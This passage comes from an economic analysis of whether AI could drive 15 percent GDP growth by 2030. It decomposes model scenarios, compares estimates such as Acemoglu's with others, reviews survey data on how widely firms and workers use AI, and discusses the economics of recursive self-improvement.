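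The shortcut works better in the substantial scenario, where AI does 0.30 × 0.40, or 12 percent, of labour tasks. Multiplying this by the gain of 0.45 and the labour share gives a TFP gain of 0.032, compared with 0.029 from the exact equation. The four terms for output, 0.054, 0.068, −0.020 and −0.015, add up to 0.086, or 9 percent, compared with the published 8.3 percent. Fewer people have to change occupation and unemployment reaches only 4.6 percent, so the economy loses less output during the transition.

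The same shortcut shows which assumptions affect the result most. The extreme scenario gives an output gain of 0.346, which falls when any one input is replaced with its value from the substantial scenario. Lowering AI's reach from 0.5 to 0.3 reduces the output gain to 0.21, and lowering use from 0.6 to 0.4 reduces it to 0.23. The other three inputs matter less. The output gain is 0.29 with the lower gain per task, 0.29 with some new work for people, and 0.32 with the lower automation share.

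Almost halving the savings on each task reduces output only slightly, because even a modest saving moves a whole task to capital, and the additional capital raises GDP. The result also depends on investors providing that capital. An economy like this would have high GDP but little efficiency gain to share out. GDP growth of 15 percent is therefore better evidence that firms are using AI widely than that AI is very productive.

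### Turning the level into a growth rate

So far the calculation gives only how much larger the economy is in January 2030. How fast it grows depends on when the gain arrives. Korinek and colleagues assume that AI's reach and use follow logistic curves, which rise slowly at first, then faster, and level off near a ceiling. The ceiling on reach is all knowledge work, or 62.4 percent of labour tasks, and the ceiling on use is 100 percent. The gain per task rises by a steady 0.10 a year. Given the values for mid-2026 and January 2030, these rules determine the values in between.

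| Date | AI's reach (m) | Firms' use (d) | Gain per task (a) | Labour tasks that AI does | Gain in output per worker, by the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 1.4 percent | 0.01 |
| January 2027 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 2.6 percent | 0.03 |
| January 2028 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 7.5 percent | 0.08 |
| January 2029 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 17 percent | 0.19 |
| January 2030 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 30 percent | 0.35 |

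The model multiplies three rising numbers, so their product climbs much faster than any one of them. In the final year, the product doubles from 0.12 to 0.24. Slightly more than half of that doubling comes from firms using AI more, since use grows fastest in mid-2029. AI's reach grows fastest at the start of 2028.

The published growth rate follows from this timing. In the year to January 2030, GDP grows by 2.0 percent without AI and by 15.4 percent in the extreme scenario. Working backwards puts the scenario's GDP about 16 percent above the no-AI path in January 2029 and 32 percent above it a year later, so almost half of the scenario's gain comes in its final year.

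This makes the headline figure very sensitive to speed. If AI's reach, use and gain per task took seven years to get to the same values, instead of three and a half, the economy would end up about as far above the no-AI path, but by a rough calculation growth in the final year would be about 9 percent. We also can't learn much from the growth figures for 2026 and 2027, because the extreme scenario's shortcut gain is only 0.08 by January 2028. Korinek and colleagues point out that almost all of the divergence between their three scenarios comes after 2027.

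### Efficiency and additional capital

TFP grows by 7.3 percent in the final year. One point of this would have happened without AI, and nearly all of the other 6.3 come from tasks becoming cheaper. Capital and labour together account for the remaining 8.1 points of GDP growth. Labour's contribution is negative because employment is falling, even though the labour force is still growing slightly, so capital contributes more than 8.1 points.

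By January 2030 the capital stock is 56 percent larger than on the no-AI path (0.447 in logarithms). Capital's share of income averages about 47 percent over the period, so the extra capital adds about 0.21 to log output. Employment is about 8 percent lower, which subtracts a little under 0.05. Adding the TFP gain of 0.126 gives 0.29, close to the actual 0.281. The two figures differ because the income shares keep changing and the TFP index uses the prices of the starting year.

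A country can raise its TFP without saving more, but it has to pay for new capital out of current output or borrow from abroad. A large part of the 15.4 percent therefore comes from investments that someone would have to make between now and 2030.

### A level effect in progress

The 15 percent is the annual growth rate during a one-time rise in the level of GDP. The model has no mechanism that would raise the long-run growth rate by nearly that much. Growth is fast only while many tasks remain to be automated and firms automate them quickly.

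Extending the model's curves beyond 2030 gives a rough estimate of how long the rapid growth would last. In 2029, AI takes over another 13 percent of the economy's labour tasks. On the extended curves, it takes over about 12 percent in 2030, 9 percent in 2031 and 5 percent in 2032. By then it does 57 percent of all labour tasks, and it can do at most 62.4 percent. GDP growth would stay close to its peak for perhaps another year after the scenario ends, and then fall.

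Growth would not fall all the way back to 2 percent if AI kept getting cheaper. In the model, a continued rise of 0.10 a year in the gain per task would still add about 2.5 percentage points a year to TFP growth in the mid-2030s. This contribution shrinks over time because the knowledge work that AI does cheaply makes up a shrinking share of spending.

Past technologies show the same rise and fall in growth on a much smaller scale. For the wave of information technology in the United States, Aghion and Bunel (2024) report in *AI and Growth* that labour productivity grew by 1.4 percent a year from 1984 to 1995, 2.2 percent from 1996 to 2007, and 1.0 percent from 2008 to 2017. They expect the productivity gains from using AI to produce goods and services to stop in the same way once the whole economy has adopted it. In their view, only AI's help in finding new ideas could raise the growth rate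 permanently.

Trammell and Korinek explain how production would have to change for fast growth to last. Today capital and labour are complements, so adding machines without adding labour soon yields little, and sustained growth depends on technology that makes workers more productive. If machines became good enough substitutes for workers in general, they could build more machines without more labour. In the simplest case, total output is A × K + B × L, where K is capital, L is labour, and A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Capital then grows exponentially even if A stays constant, and growth speeds up if A rises.

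The extreme scenario falls well short of this condition. AI is a perfect substitute for a worker in the tasks it can do, but people still do all the building, cooking and cleaning, and more machines cannot make up for a shortage of that work. This is why a scenario with 15 percent growth in 2030 is a poor guide to growth in 2040.

### The same theorem with smaller inputs

One of the lowest estimates of AI's effect on growth also comes from Hulten's theorem. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, argues that as long as AI works by lowering the cost of tasks, its effect on productivity depends on the fraction of tasks it affects and the average saving on each. The MIT Stone Center puts the 2024 estimate at a TFP gain of 0.66 percent over ten years, or 0.07 points a year. Aghion and Bunel put their own inputs into the same formula and got 6.8 percent over ten years, about ten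 times as much.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI can affect | 20 percent | 60 percent | 50 percent |
| Share of those for which firms use AI | 23 percent | 50 percent | 60 percent |
| Share of tasks that AI ends up doing | 4.6 percent | 30 percent | 30 percent |
| Saving per task | 27 percent | 40 percent | 55 percent (0.80 in logarithms) |
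| Labour share | 53.5 percent | 57 percent | 60 percent |
| TFP gain from the formula | 0.66 percent | 6.8 percent | 14.4 percent |
| Period | ten years | ten years | to January 2030 |

The extreme scenario's gain is about 22 times Acemoglu's. AI does 6.5 times as many tasks, and the saving entered in the formula is three times as large. The difference in the labour share raises the gain by about another 12 percent. Part of the threefold difference in the saving comes from units. Acemoglu's 27 percent would be 0.31 in logarithms, and on that scale the extreme scenario's saving is about 2.5 times as large.

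The inputs come from different interpretations of a small number of studies. Acemoglu takes the share of tasks within AI's reach, 19.9 percent, from ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. The extreme scenario's 50 percent comes from near the high end of the same ratings, so much of the gap depends on whether one counts tasks that a language model could do only with additional software. Aghion and Bunel prefer a study by Pizzinelli and colleagues (2023), which looks at workers' abilities rather than their tasks and finds that 60 percent of US jobs are exposed to AI. Aghion and Bunel assume that the share of GDP is similar.

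Acemoglu's figure of 23 percent for use is the most doubtful input. It comes from Svanberg and colleagues (2024), who estimated the share of tasks for which US firms would profit from adopting computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. Aghion and Bunel object that the figure holds the price of AI constant for ten years, and that computer vision is a poor guide to AI that works with language. If computing costs fall by 22 percent a year, which is one estimate for recent years, Svanberg and colleagues' projections imply that about half of the tasks would be worth automating within a decade, or about 80 percent if costs halve every year. This objection seems right, and it alone would roughly double or triple Acemoglu's result.

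Acemoglu estimates the saving per task by averaging two experiments, one with professional writing tasks and one with customer service staff. He leaves out a third, in which programmers worked 56 percent faster, because it tested such a narrow task. Aghion and Bunel include it, which raises the average from 27 to 40 percent. Acemoglu also argues for a lower figure. In a passage that Cunningham (2025) quotes in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, he says that the early experiments tested tasks that are easy to learn, and that many later gains will have to come from harder ones, where the right decision depends on context. With that adjustment, the ten-year gain falls below 0.53 percent.

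The models in those experiments are several generations old, so the 27 percent probably understates what AI now saves on the tasks tested. But the point about harder tasks also applies to the extreme scenario, which assumes that the average saving will keep rising while AI spreads from about 2 percent of knowledge work to almost half.

Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario almost reproduces Acemoglu's result, but by January 2030 rather than over ten years. In this scenario, AI does 4 percent of labour tasks and TFP rises by 0.7 percent. GDP rises by 1.6 percent, more than twice as much, because investors add capital in response. Comparing Acemoglu's 0.66 percent with the extreme scenario's 32 percent exaggerates the disagreement, because the first figure is for TFP and the second is for GDP.

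Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) adds a timetable to Acemoglu's framework, based on how the commercial web and cloud computing spread. According to Cunningham's summary, it assumes that AI could substantially affect 40 percent of GDP, that firms will profitably automate only 23 percent of the exposed tasks, and that the saving on labour costs will grow from 25 to 40 percent. AI then adds 1.5 percent to productivity and GDP by 2035, nearly 3 percent by 2055 and 3.7 percent by 2075. Its contribution to annual growth peaks at 0.2 points in 2032. As in the extreme scenario, growth speeds up and then slows as adoption runs its course, but the increase is far smaller and the process takes decades.

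Aghion and Bunel, like the extreme scenario, assume that AI does 30 percent of tasks. Their average saving of 40 percent is about 0.51 in logarithms, almost two-thirds of the extreme scenario's 0.80. But their gain arrives over ten years and adds 0.68 points a year to TFP growth, while the extreme scenario's arrives mostly within three and a half years and adds about 3.5 points a year. The speed at which firms hand work over to AI is therefore the assumption that matters most for a year of 15 percent growth.

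## How fast firms would have to adopt AI

Most published figures on AI adoption count the firms or people who use AI at all. The diffusion share in the model by Korinek and colleagues is instead the share of task instances done with AI. If a company uses AI for 3 of its next 100 contract reviews, its diffusion share for that task is 3 percent, but adoption surveys would still count it as an AI user. Adoption figures can therefore approach 100 percent while the diffusion share is still small.

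In the extreme scenario, the diffusion share rises from 0.10 in mid-2026 to 0.60 in January 2030. AI can also do more tasks by then, so the share of labour tasks it actually does rises from 1.4 to 30 percent.

On the S-shaped adoption curve that the model uses, the ratio of work done with AI to work done without it grows at a constant rate, so its doubling time is a simple measure of adoption speed. The ratio rises 13.5-fold, from 0.10/0.90, or 0.11, to 0.60/0.40, or 1.5. This requires it to double about every 11 months, compared with every 16 months in the substantial scenario and every three years in the modest one.

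The starting value and the 2030 values are both judgements. In late 2025, 18 percent of US firms used AI, and those firms employed 32 percent of workers. Korinek and colleagues set the starting value well below either figure because firms that have adopted AI use it on few tasks, and only some of the time. They describe the 2030 values as slower than the recent adoption of leading language models, and they also considered that earlier technologies spread much more slowly. They asked US adults to estimate, of the work tasks AI can do, the share people would use it for in 2030. The median answer was 40 percent, and a quarter of respondents said 61 percent or more, which is about the level the extreme scenario assumes (0.60).

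### Firms and workers that use AI

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey is the main source of data on firms' use of AI. Every two weeks the Bureau surveys 200,000 businesses from a panel of 1.2 million, so each firm answers once every twelve weeks (Willison, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, 2026). The share of firms that had used AI in the previous two weeks rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent in late 2025, according to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). The Bureau then widened its question from AI used in producing goods or services to AI used in any business function, and the share jumped to about 18 percent. More than half of the rise from 3.7 to 18 percent therefore comes from the new wording.

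AI use has kept rising under the new question. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's tabulation of the Census data, shows that 17.3 percent of firms used AI in mid-November 2025 and 24.6 percent in early October 2026. Later in October the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" in the question with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order, and the next two readings were 24.2 and 25.0 percent. Use is much higher among firms with at least 250 employees, where Willison finds that it rose from about 30 percent in February to 40.7 percent in October.

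Firms have been fairly good at predicting their own adoption a few months ahead. In the last quarter of 2025, over 20 percent expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21 percent did so in the second quarter of 2026, according to a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper summarised by TechInformed. The Federal Reserve (2026) found a similar match for the first half of 2025. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 20 to 23 percent of firms expected to be using AI six months later, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and the actual share was slightly higher. Firms expected a steady rise of a few percentage points. But six-month plans are little guide to adoption in 2029, when it rises fastest in the extreme scenario.

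None of these figures measures how much work firms give to AI, which Census researchers asked about in a supplement covering November 2025 to January 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 57 percent of the firms using AI had it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Among firms whose workers used generative AI themselves, 65 percent limited it to three or fewer kinds of task. Two-thirds of the firms using AI relied on it only to help workers with tasks, not to take tasks over.

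A survey's definition of use matters even more when executives answer. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 percent of the executives' firms used AI. More than two-thirds of the executives used it regularly, but for an average of 1.5 hours a week, less than 4 percent of a 40-hour week. They expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, which is much closer to the gain in the modest scenario than in the extreme one.

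The most detailed source on workers' use of AI is the Real-Time Population Survey, which questions about 5,000 adults aged 18 to 64 online each quarter. Its designers modelled it on the government's main labour market survey and weight the answers to match the workforce. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 45 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs in May 2026. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which uses the same survey, gives 40.5 percent for August. With around 3,500 workers in each wave, chance alone would rarely produce a fall that large, so the May figure was too high, the August figure is too low, or some people have stopped using generative AI for their jobs.

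Other surveys give very different levels of AI use at work. A Federal Reserve survey of households in October 2025 found that one in four workers used generative AI on the job (The Washington Times, 2026), while the Real-Time Population Survey put the share at about 41 percent a month later (Allen, 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*). The share also depends on how often people must use AI to be counted as users. In Gallup's February 2026 poll of 23,717 employees, half used AI at work, but only 28 percent used it daily or weekly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*.

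### How much of the work

Bick and colleagues come closest to measuring the diffusion share directly. They show workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation, ask which ones they perform, and then ask for which of those they regularly use generative AI. They call the pattern they found "widespread but shallow". In the four survey waves from August 2025 to May 2026, two in five tasks had an adoption rate above 20 percent, but only 2.8 percent of tasks had a rate above 50 percent. The highest rate, 61 percent, was for reading documents to gather technical information.

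These rates count workers who regularly use AI for a task, and they presumably don't use it every time. Even for the task where AI is most popular today, the share of instances done with AI is probably below 60 percent, while the extreme scenario has an average of 60 percent across all the tasks AI can do.

Workers spent 4.1 percent of all work hours using generative AI in late 2024 and 6.3 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, which uses the same survey. The share of workers using it in a given week rose from 28.2 to 39.2 percent over roughly the same period, so about three-quarters of the growth in hours came from additional users. In the detailed survey results, average weekly hours per user have been flat since November 2024. The share of work hours spent using generative AI fell to 5.3 percent in August 2026.

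However, the scenario's starting point may be too low. In August workers reported that AI saved them time equal to 2.1 percent of all work hours. The tasks they use AI for now take 5.3 of every 100 work hours and would have taken 7.4 without it, so people already use AI on about 7 percent of the economy's work, five times the 1.4 percent in the model. From 7 percent, AI's share would have to grow only about fourfold by 2030. The estimate depends on workers' memory of their own week, and AI may not have improved their work in every hour they had a chatbot open. In a paper on the late-2024 data, Bick, Blandin and Deming could say only that AI assisted between 1 and 5 percent of work hours.

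Hours spent using AI become a worse measure of adoption as AI agents improve, because an agent that works unattended takes hardly any of a worker's time. A firm could give AI far more work while its staff spend the same number of hours using it, or fewer. Time saved should reflect more of this change, but it rose only from 1.6 to 2.2 percent of work hours between late 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

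The time savings are also very uneven. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) reports a Northeastern University survey from the summer of 2026 in which 9 percent of workers said AI saved them eight or more hours a week. They accounted for more than half of all the hours saved, while 55 percent of workers did not use AI for work even once a month. In the extreme scenario, AI takes over about 43 percent of knowledge work outright, or 17 hours of a 40-hour week for the average knowledge worker. That is about twice the eight-hour minimum for the survey's top group.

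### How fast earlier technologies spread

Korinek and colleagues cite three classic studies for the claim that technologies used to spread much more slowly, but the studies support it to very different degrees.

In the late 1930s, Iowa farmers went from planting higher-yielding hybrid corn on 10 percent of their corn acreage to planting it on 90 percent in about four years. Farmers in the South started later and switched more slowly, which Zvi Griliches, in a 1957 study, explained mostly by how profitable the new seed was in each region. At Iowa's pace, the diffusion share would go from 0.10 to 0.60 in about two and a half years, faster than in the extreme scenario. Farmers planted hybrid seed in the same fields with much the same equipment, so they had to change little else about the farm.

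Paul David's 1990 paper on electric motors describes a slow adoption. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, yet in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in US factories. Their share took about two more decades to reach half. In older factories, a single steam engine drove every machine through long shafts and belts. Replacing the engine with one large electric motor saved little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor, because managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work and put up lighter, single-storey buildings. Owners had little reason to make these changes while their old factories were still usable.

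Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, with shorter lags for newer technologies. They measured the time until a country starts to use a technology, and American firms already use AI, so the lag has little bearing on the extreme scenario.

The doubling time of the odds puts these cases on the same scale as the scenarios and the recent surveys.

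| What spread | Start | End | Period | Doubling time of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion share, extreme scenario | 10 percent | 60 percent | 3.5 years | 0.9 years |
| Diffusion share, substantial scenario | 10 percent | 40 percent | 3.5 years | 1.4 years |
| Diffusion share, modest scenario | 10 percent | 20 percent | 3.5 years | 3.0 years |
| US firms that use AI | 17.3 percent | 24.6 percent | November 2025 to October 2026 | 1.4 years |
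| US firms with 250 or more employees that use AI | about 30 percent | 40.7 percent | February to October 2026 | about 1 year |
| Workers who use generative AI for work in a given week | 28.2 percent | 39.2 percent | third quarter of 2024 to second quarter of 2026 | 2.4 years |
| Work hours spent using generative AI | 4.1 percent | 6.3 percent | roughly the same | about 2.5 years |
| Hybrid seed, share of Iowa's corn acreage | 10 percent | 90 percent | about 4 years | 0.6 years |
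| Electric motors, share of factory power | under 5 percent | about 50 percent | about 20 years | about 5 years |

Firms are starting to use AI at the pace of the substantial scenario, and large firms at close to the pace of the extreme one. The hours of work done with AI are growing at a pace nearer to the modest scenario. For AI to do 30 percent of all labour tasks by 2030, the ratio of tasks it does to tasks it doesn't would have to double every 1.4 years even from the higher starting share of 7 percent, and every 0.7 years from the model's 1.4 percent.

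### What slows firms down

Moll and Imas put fast, economy-wide automation first among the five assumptions that must all hold for double-digit growth. They agree that AI's capabilities are growing extremely fast, but question how quickly the rest of the economy can use them. Adapting Milton Friedman's phrase about monetary policy, they expect AI to affect growth with "long and variable lags". They also suspect that people who work in AI extrapolate from their own surroundings. Survey data support this suspicion, since about 79 percent of software developers use generative AI at work, compared with 30 percent of customer service representatives and 8 percent of receptionists. But the extreme scenario doesn't require economy-wide automation, since people would still do manual work.

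Differences in what AI can do explain only part of these gaps. Bick and colleagues compared actual AI use with the use predicted from ratings of AI's abilities. Predicted use was 54 percent for receptionists. It was 52 percent for bank tellers, whose actual use was 18 percent, and 56 percent for data entry clerks, whose actual use was 27 percent. Clerical workers may have weaker technical skills, and their employers may forbid them to put customers' data into a chatbot. Adoption is also low in work that involves care or safety, perhaps because someone has to answer for mistakes. Office work scores near the top of the ratings, so the extreme scenario requires these barriers to fall quickly.

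In Bick and colleagues' framework, a worker uses AI for a task when the gain outweighs the barriers to adopting it. Some barriers come from the task, such as confidential data, and others from the worker, such as a lack of practice. Better AI therefore increases use even if the barriers stay the same. Korinek and colleagues set the diffusion share and the gain per task separately, but if workers behave this way, a large gain per task would increase adoption. Scenarios that combine a high value for one with a low value for the other would then be less plausible.

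Firms also have reorganisation costs, much like the owners of David's factories. An insurer that uses AI to assess claims in minutes gains little if each file then waits a week for a manager's approval. To benefit, it has to change who approves what, retrain staff and rewrite its procedures, while still handling claims the old way.

Jobs are also harder to divide than the model assumes. Korinek and colleagues let AI take over one task instance at a time, and they acknowledge leaving out recent research that treats an occupation as a bundle of tasks. A lawyer who reviews a contract learns what is in it and uses that knowledge when she negotiates. If AI does the review, she may have to read the contract anyway, which would cancel the saving. A teacher who marks essays likewise learns what the class has misunderstood. Firms therefore have reason to leave such tasks with people even when AI could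 do each of them more cheaply.

Law can delay adoption in whole industries. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu count regulation among the credible objections to very fast growth. They reply that blocking such growth would generally take lasting coordination between countries and control over many separate developers, while the cost of training AI keeps falling. Their reply is reasonable for growth over this century, but the extreme scenario is far more vulnerable to regulation because it needs most of the change to happen in one country within three and a half years. If rules on medical records, legal advice or lending delayed adoption by only a few years, growth could miss 15 percent in 2029 even if it eventually became fast.

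### What could speed them up

AI has advantages that electric motors lacked. A company adopting AI needs no new building and often no new equipment, since the computing happens in data centres that other firms pay to build. Workers can start without waiting for their employer, and Bonney and colleagues find that some do. This removes the user's machinery costs, but firms still have to reorganise, which was the slower part in David's factories.

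AI agents could reduce that cost too. An agent can use a firm's existing software much as an employee does, and it can write the code that connects one system to another, which firms otherwise pay consultants to do. If this works well, agents would do part of the work of their own adoption, which electric motors could not. This is plausible, but no survey yet measures how much integration work agents do. Managers would still have to decide what an agent may see, what it may do without approval, and who is responsible when it makes a mistake.

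Firms that are slow to adopt AI could also lose business to new firms that build their operations around it. Yotzov and colleagues find higher AI use at younger and more productive firms, which fits this idea. New firms usually start small, though, and in the October Census data only 23 percent of firms with one to four employees used AI, well below the rate among large firms. A new insurer or hospital also needs licences, staff and customers. Competition could replace many slow firms over ten or fifteen years, but before 2030 it is more likely to push existing firms to change.

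Bick and colleagues find that experienced users apply AI to more of their tasks, and that people who adopt it at work are more likely to adopt it outside work. They think workers may need to learn to use AI only once and can then extend it to other things. If so, the many people who started in the past two years will use it more heavily as they gain experience, though hours per user have stayed flat so far.

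The most common reply to the sceptics is that adoption has already been faster than for earlier technologies. According to Harvard University, generative AI reached about 44 percent of workers in a third of the time that personal computers took. This is good evidence that people are willing to try AI and can easily get access to it. But the comparison counts anyone who uses the technology even a little for work, so it doesn't show how fast firms would hand over most of the work they could. On the extreme path, the share of labour tasks that AI does almost doubles between mid-2026 and January 2027, then nearly triples during 2027. Time saved at work should start to climb steeply at about the same time, but it fell from 2.2 to 2.1 percent of work hours between May and August 2026.

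## Recursive self-improvement and the growth of ideas

Anthropic thinks the extreme scenario would likely require recursively self-improving AI. People who expect very fast growth often combine this idea with a broader one, that AI will speed up invention in every field, from medicine to building materials. The 15 percent figure depends heavily on AI research but very little on research in other fields, because nearly all the growth in 2029 comes from AI doing existing office work more cheaply. If AI became far better at improving AI while drug development continued at its old pace, growth that year would be nearly the same as in the scenario. The scenario would fail if AI stopped improving tomorrow, even if today's models helped scientists a great deal.

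### New ideas in the model

Korinek and colleagues describe invention with a standard equation from growth theory:

growth rate of ideas = ν × R ÷ A^2.86.

A is the stock of ideas, R is research input (everything the economy spends on research), and ν is a constant that sets the scale. Twice as much research produces ideas twice as fast. The equation divides by a power of A because ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Once the stock has doubled, keeping it growing at the same rate takes 2^2.86, or about 7.3, times as much research. Korinek's team got the exponent by converting an estimate from a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues into the units of their own model.

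Without AI, ideas grow by 1.67 percent a year. To sustain that, research spending has to grow 2.86 times as fast, or 4.8 percent a year, which is more than twice the growth rate of GDP. Korinek and colleagues therefore assume that research spending rises from 3.5 percent of GDP in 2024 to 4.1 percent in 2030, with or without AI.

AI adds to research only by making the economy larger. Research takes the same share of GDP on every path, so when GDP is 0.28 above the no-AI path in logarithms, as it is in January 2030 in the extreme scenario, research input is too. The effect on ideas follows in three steps:

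- The gain stops growing once ideas have become hard enough to find to cancel out the additional research. This happens when 2.86 times the gain equals 0.28. Since 1/2.86 is 0.35, the gain is 0.35 × 0.28, or 0.098, and the stock of ideas ends up about 10 percent above the no-AI path.
- The economy approaches that level slowly. Even if research jumped by 0.28 at once and stayed there, half of the gain would take about 13 years to arrive.
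- In the scenario, most of the additional research comes very late, so in January 2030 the stock is only 0.61 percent above the no-AI path.

With a labour share of 60 percent, this adds about 0.4 percent to TFP, out of a total rise of 13.4 percent. Korinek and colleagues call this small effect surprising and attribute it to physical tasks, which still hold research back.

The result depends on tying research to GDP, which assumes that a research budget buys the same mix of goods and services as the rest of the economy, including plenty of work that AI can't do. Real research probably contains more desk work than the average dollar of GDP, so AI could raise research input by more than 32 percent. In a rough calculation with the same equation, doubling research input from the start of 2027 would put the stock of ideas 4.5 percent above the no-AI path by 2030 and add just under one percentage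 point a year to TFP growth. A tenfold increase would put the stock 32 percent above that path and raise TFP by about 18 percent, more than cheaper office work does in the extreme scenario. But a tenfold increase within months is hard to believe in fields where researchers have to wait for clinical trials or build test plants.

The model also fixes AI's progress in advance, so Korinek and colleagues write that the gains from self-improvement can be thought of as "hard-coded" into the gain per task. The scenario therefore assumes that self-improvement succeeds. Judging whether that is likely requires models in which better AI speeds up the next round of AI research. Korinek and colleagues suggest further work on the link from research to AI, which their model omits.

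### When progress feeds on itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that people use the term "recursive self-improvement" inconsistently. Some apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would include most technologies in history, while others apply it only to a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. Cunningham and colleagues prefer to ask when AI progress would keep speeding up without growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers and computing power. They call this self-sustaining acceleration.

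Full automation would not guarantee an intelligence explosion, although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set one off. The outcome depends on whether better AI increases research faster than further improvements become harder to find.

Suppose that each time AI software doubles in quality, it needs 1.74 times as much research to keep improving at the same pace. Suppose also that AI does all the research, and that doubling the software's quality doubles the amount of research it does on the same chips. Each doubling then produces twice as much research when only 1.74 times as much is needed, so progress becomes 15 percent faster, and each doubling takes 13 percent less time than the one before. If the first took a year, infinitely many would fit into less than eight years, which is how a singularity arises in the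 mathematics.

If AI does only half of the research, a fixed number of people must do the rest. Assuming the two kinds of work count equally and can partly substitute for each other, software that is twice as good multiplies total research by the square root of 2, or about 1.41. Keeping the pace constant would take a factor of 1.74, so software improves 19 percent more slowly after each doubling, and its growth rate eventually falls toward zero.

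In general, the loop sustains itself when the return to research, multiplied by the share of research that AI does, exceeds 1. The return to research is the number of times the software doubles, in the long run, for each doubling of research effort. In the example the return is 1.25, so AI has to do more than 80 percent of the research. In the model by Korinek and colleagues, the return for ideas in the economy as a whole is 0.35, so the product would be far below 1 even with complete automation.

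### Feedback through the whole economy

A low return for ideas in general doesn't rule out accelerating growth, because output can also feed back into research in other ways. Korinek and colleagues model one of them, in which 1 percent more ideas eventually makes the economy about 1 percent larger, which pays for 1 percent more research, which yields another 0.35 percent of ideas. The next round yields 0.12 percent, and the rounds keep shrinking, so the total gain is about one and a half times the original. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, growth explodes instead if every dollar spent on running AI ultimately returns more than a dollar of output.

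Anton Korinek also published a model with stronger feedback in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), written with Davidson, Halperin and one other economist. The model links several research sectors, so that progress in one makes research in the others more productive. Better software, for example, could help engineers design better chips, which run more software. Economic growth also pays for more research. In a simple simulation that follows recent trends in AI, automating all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent it if automation advances fast enough.

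The same economist is thus an author of both a model in which AI raises the stock of ideas by 0.61 percent and one in which growth becomes infinite. The results differ mainly because better ideas only make people more productive in the Anthropic model, leaving AI unchanged, while in the model with sector links they also increase the amount of research that machines do. The simulation is of little use for predicting 2029, however. It starts from fully automated software research, which no laboratory has reached, and takes up to six years from there, while the extreme scenario allows only three and a half.

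Aghion and colleagues are more doubtful about explosive growth. The economist William Baumol observed in 1967 that industries with slow productivity growth take up a rising share of the economy, so that growth comes to depend on what is essential and hard to improve. Aghion and colleagues apply this to invention. If AI designs a thousand new materials in a day but a technician needs a week to test each one, testing limits the rate of invention. They conclude that slow steps like this can prevent explosive growth even when AI automates the production of ideas. They add that AI could slow growth if some steps still require people and AI helps rivals take an inventor's customers more quickly, because firms would then have less reason to pay for the human part of research.

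Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) model an economy in which machines gradually take over tasks in both production and research. Growth in this economy accelerates, but slowly, because the tasks people still do limit the output of goods and ideas.

The doubters have some historical support. Research effort in the United States has grown by about 3 percent a year since the war, doubling about every 22 years, but productivity growth has not risen with it. Agglomerations' *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* cites the growing number of researchers to question whether a "country of geniuses", Dario Amodei's phrase for powerful AI, would transform growth, and argues that new ideas will still face barriers to implementation. However, a sudden thousandfold increase in researchers has never happened, and it would be very different from a doubling over two decades.

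### How strong the loop is today

A self-sustaining loop is most likely in AI software, because researchers can test an improvement within hours or days and copy it at almost no cost. Cunningham and colleagues measure progress by algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the amount of computing needed to train a model to a given level of performance. Training a model to the standard of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, took 1/700 as much computing in 2026 as in 2019.

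In their analysis, acceleration is self-sustaining if the product of three numbers exceeds 1. The first is the return to research, which they set at about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year. The second is how much a gain in efficiency improves a model's abilities. They measure abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. When efficiency rises by a factor of 2.7, the index rises by about 6.5 points. The third is how much each additional point on the index raises research effort. This number is nearly unknown, so they calculate the value it must exceed, which is 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15 percent more productive.

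A rough estimate of the actual effect is 9 percent per point. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Early in that period, studies did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster at all. By April 2026, Anthropic's own engineers estimated in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required a gain of more than tenfold.

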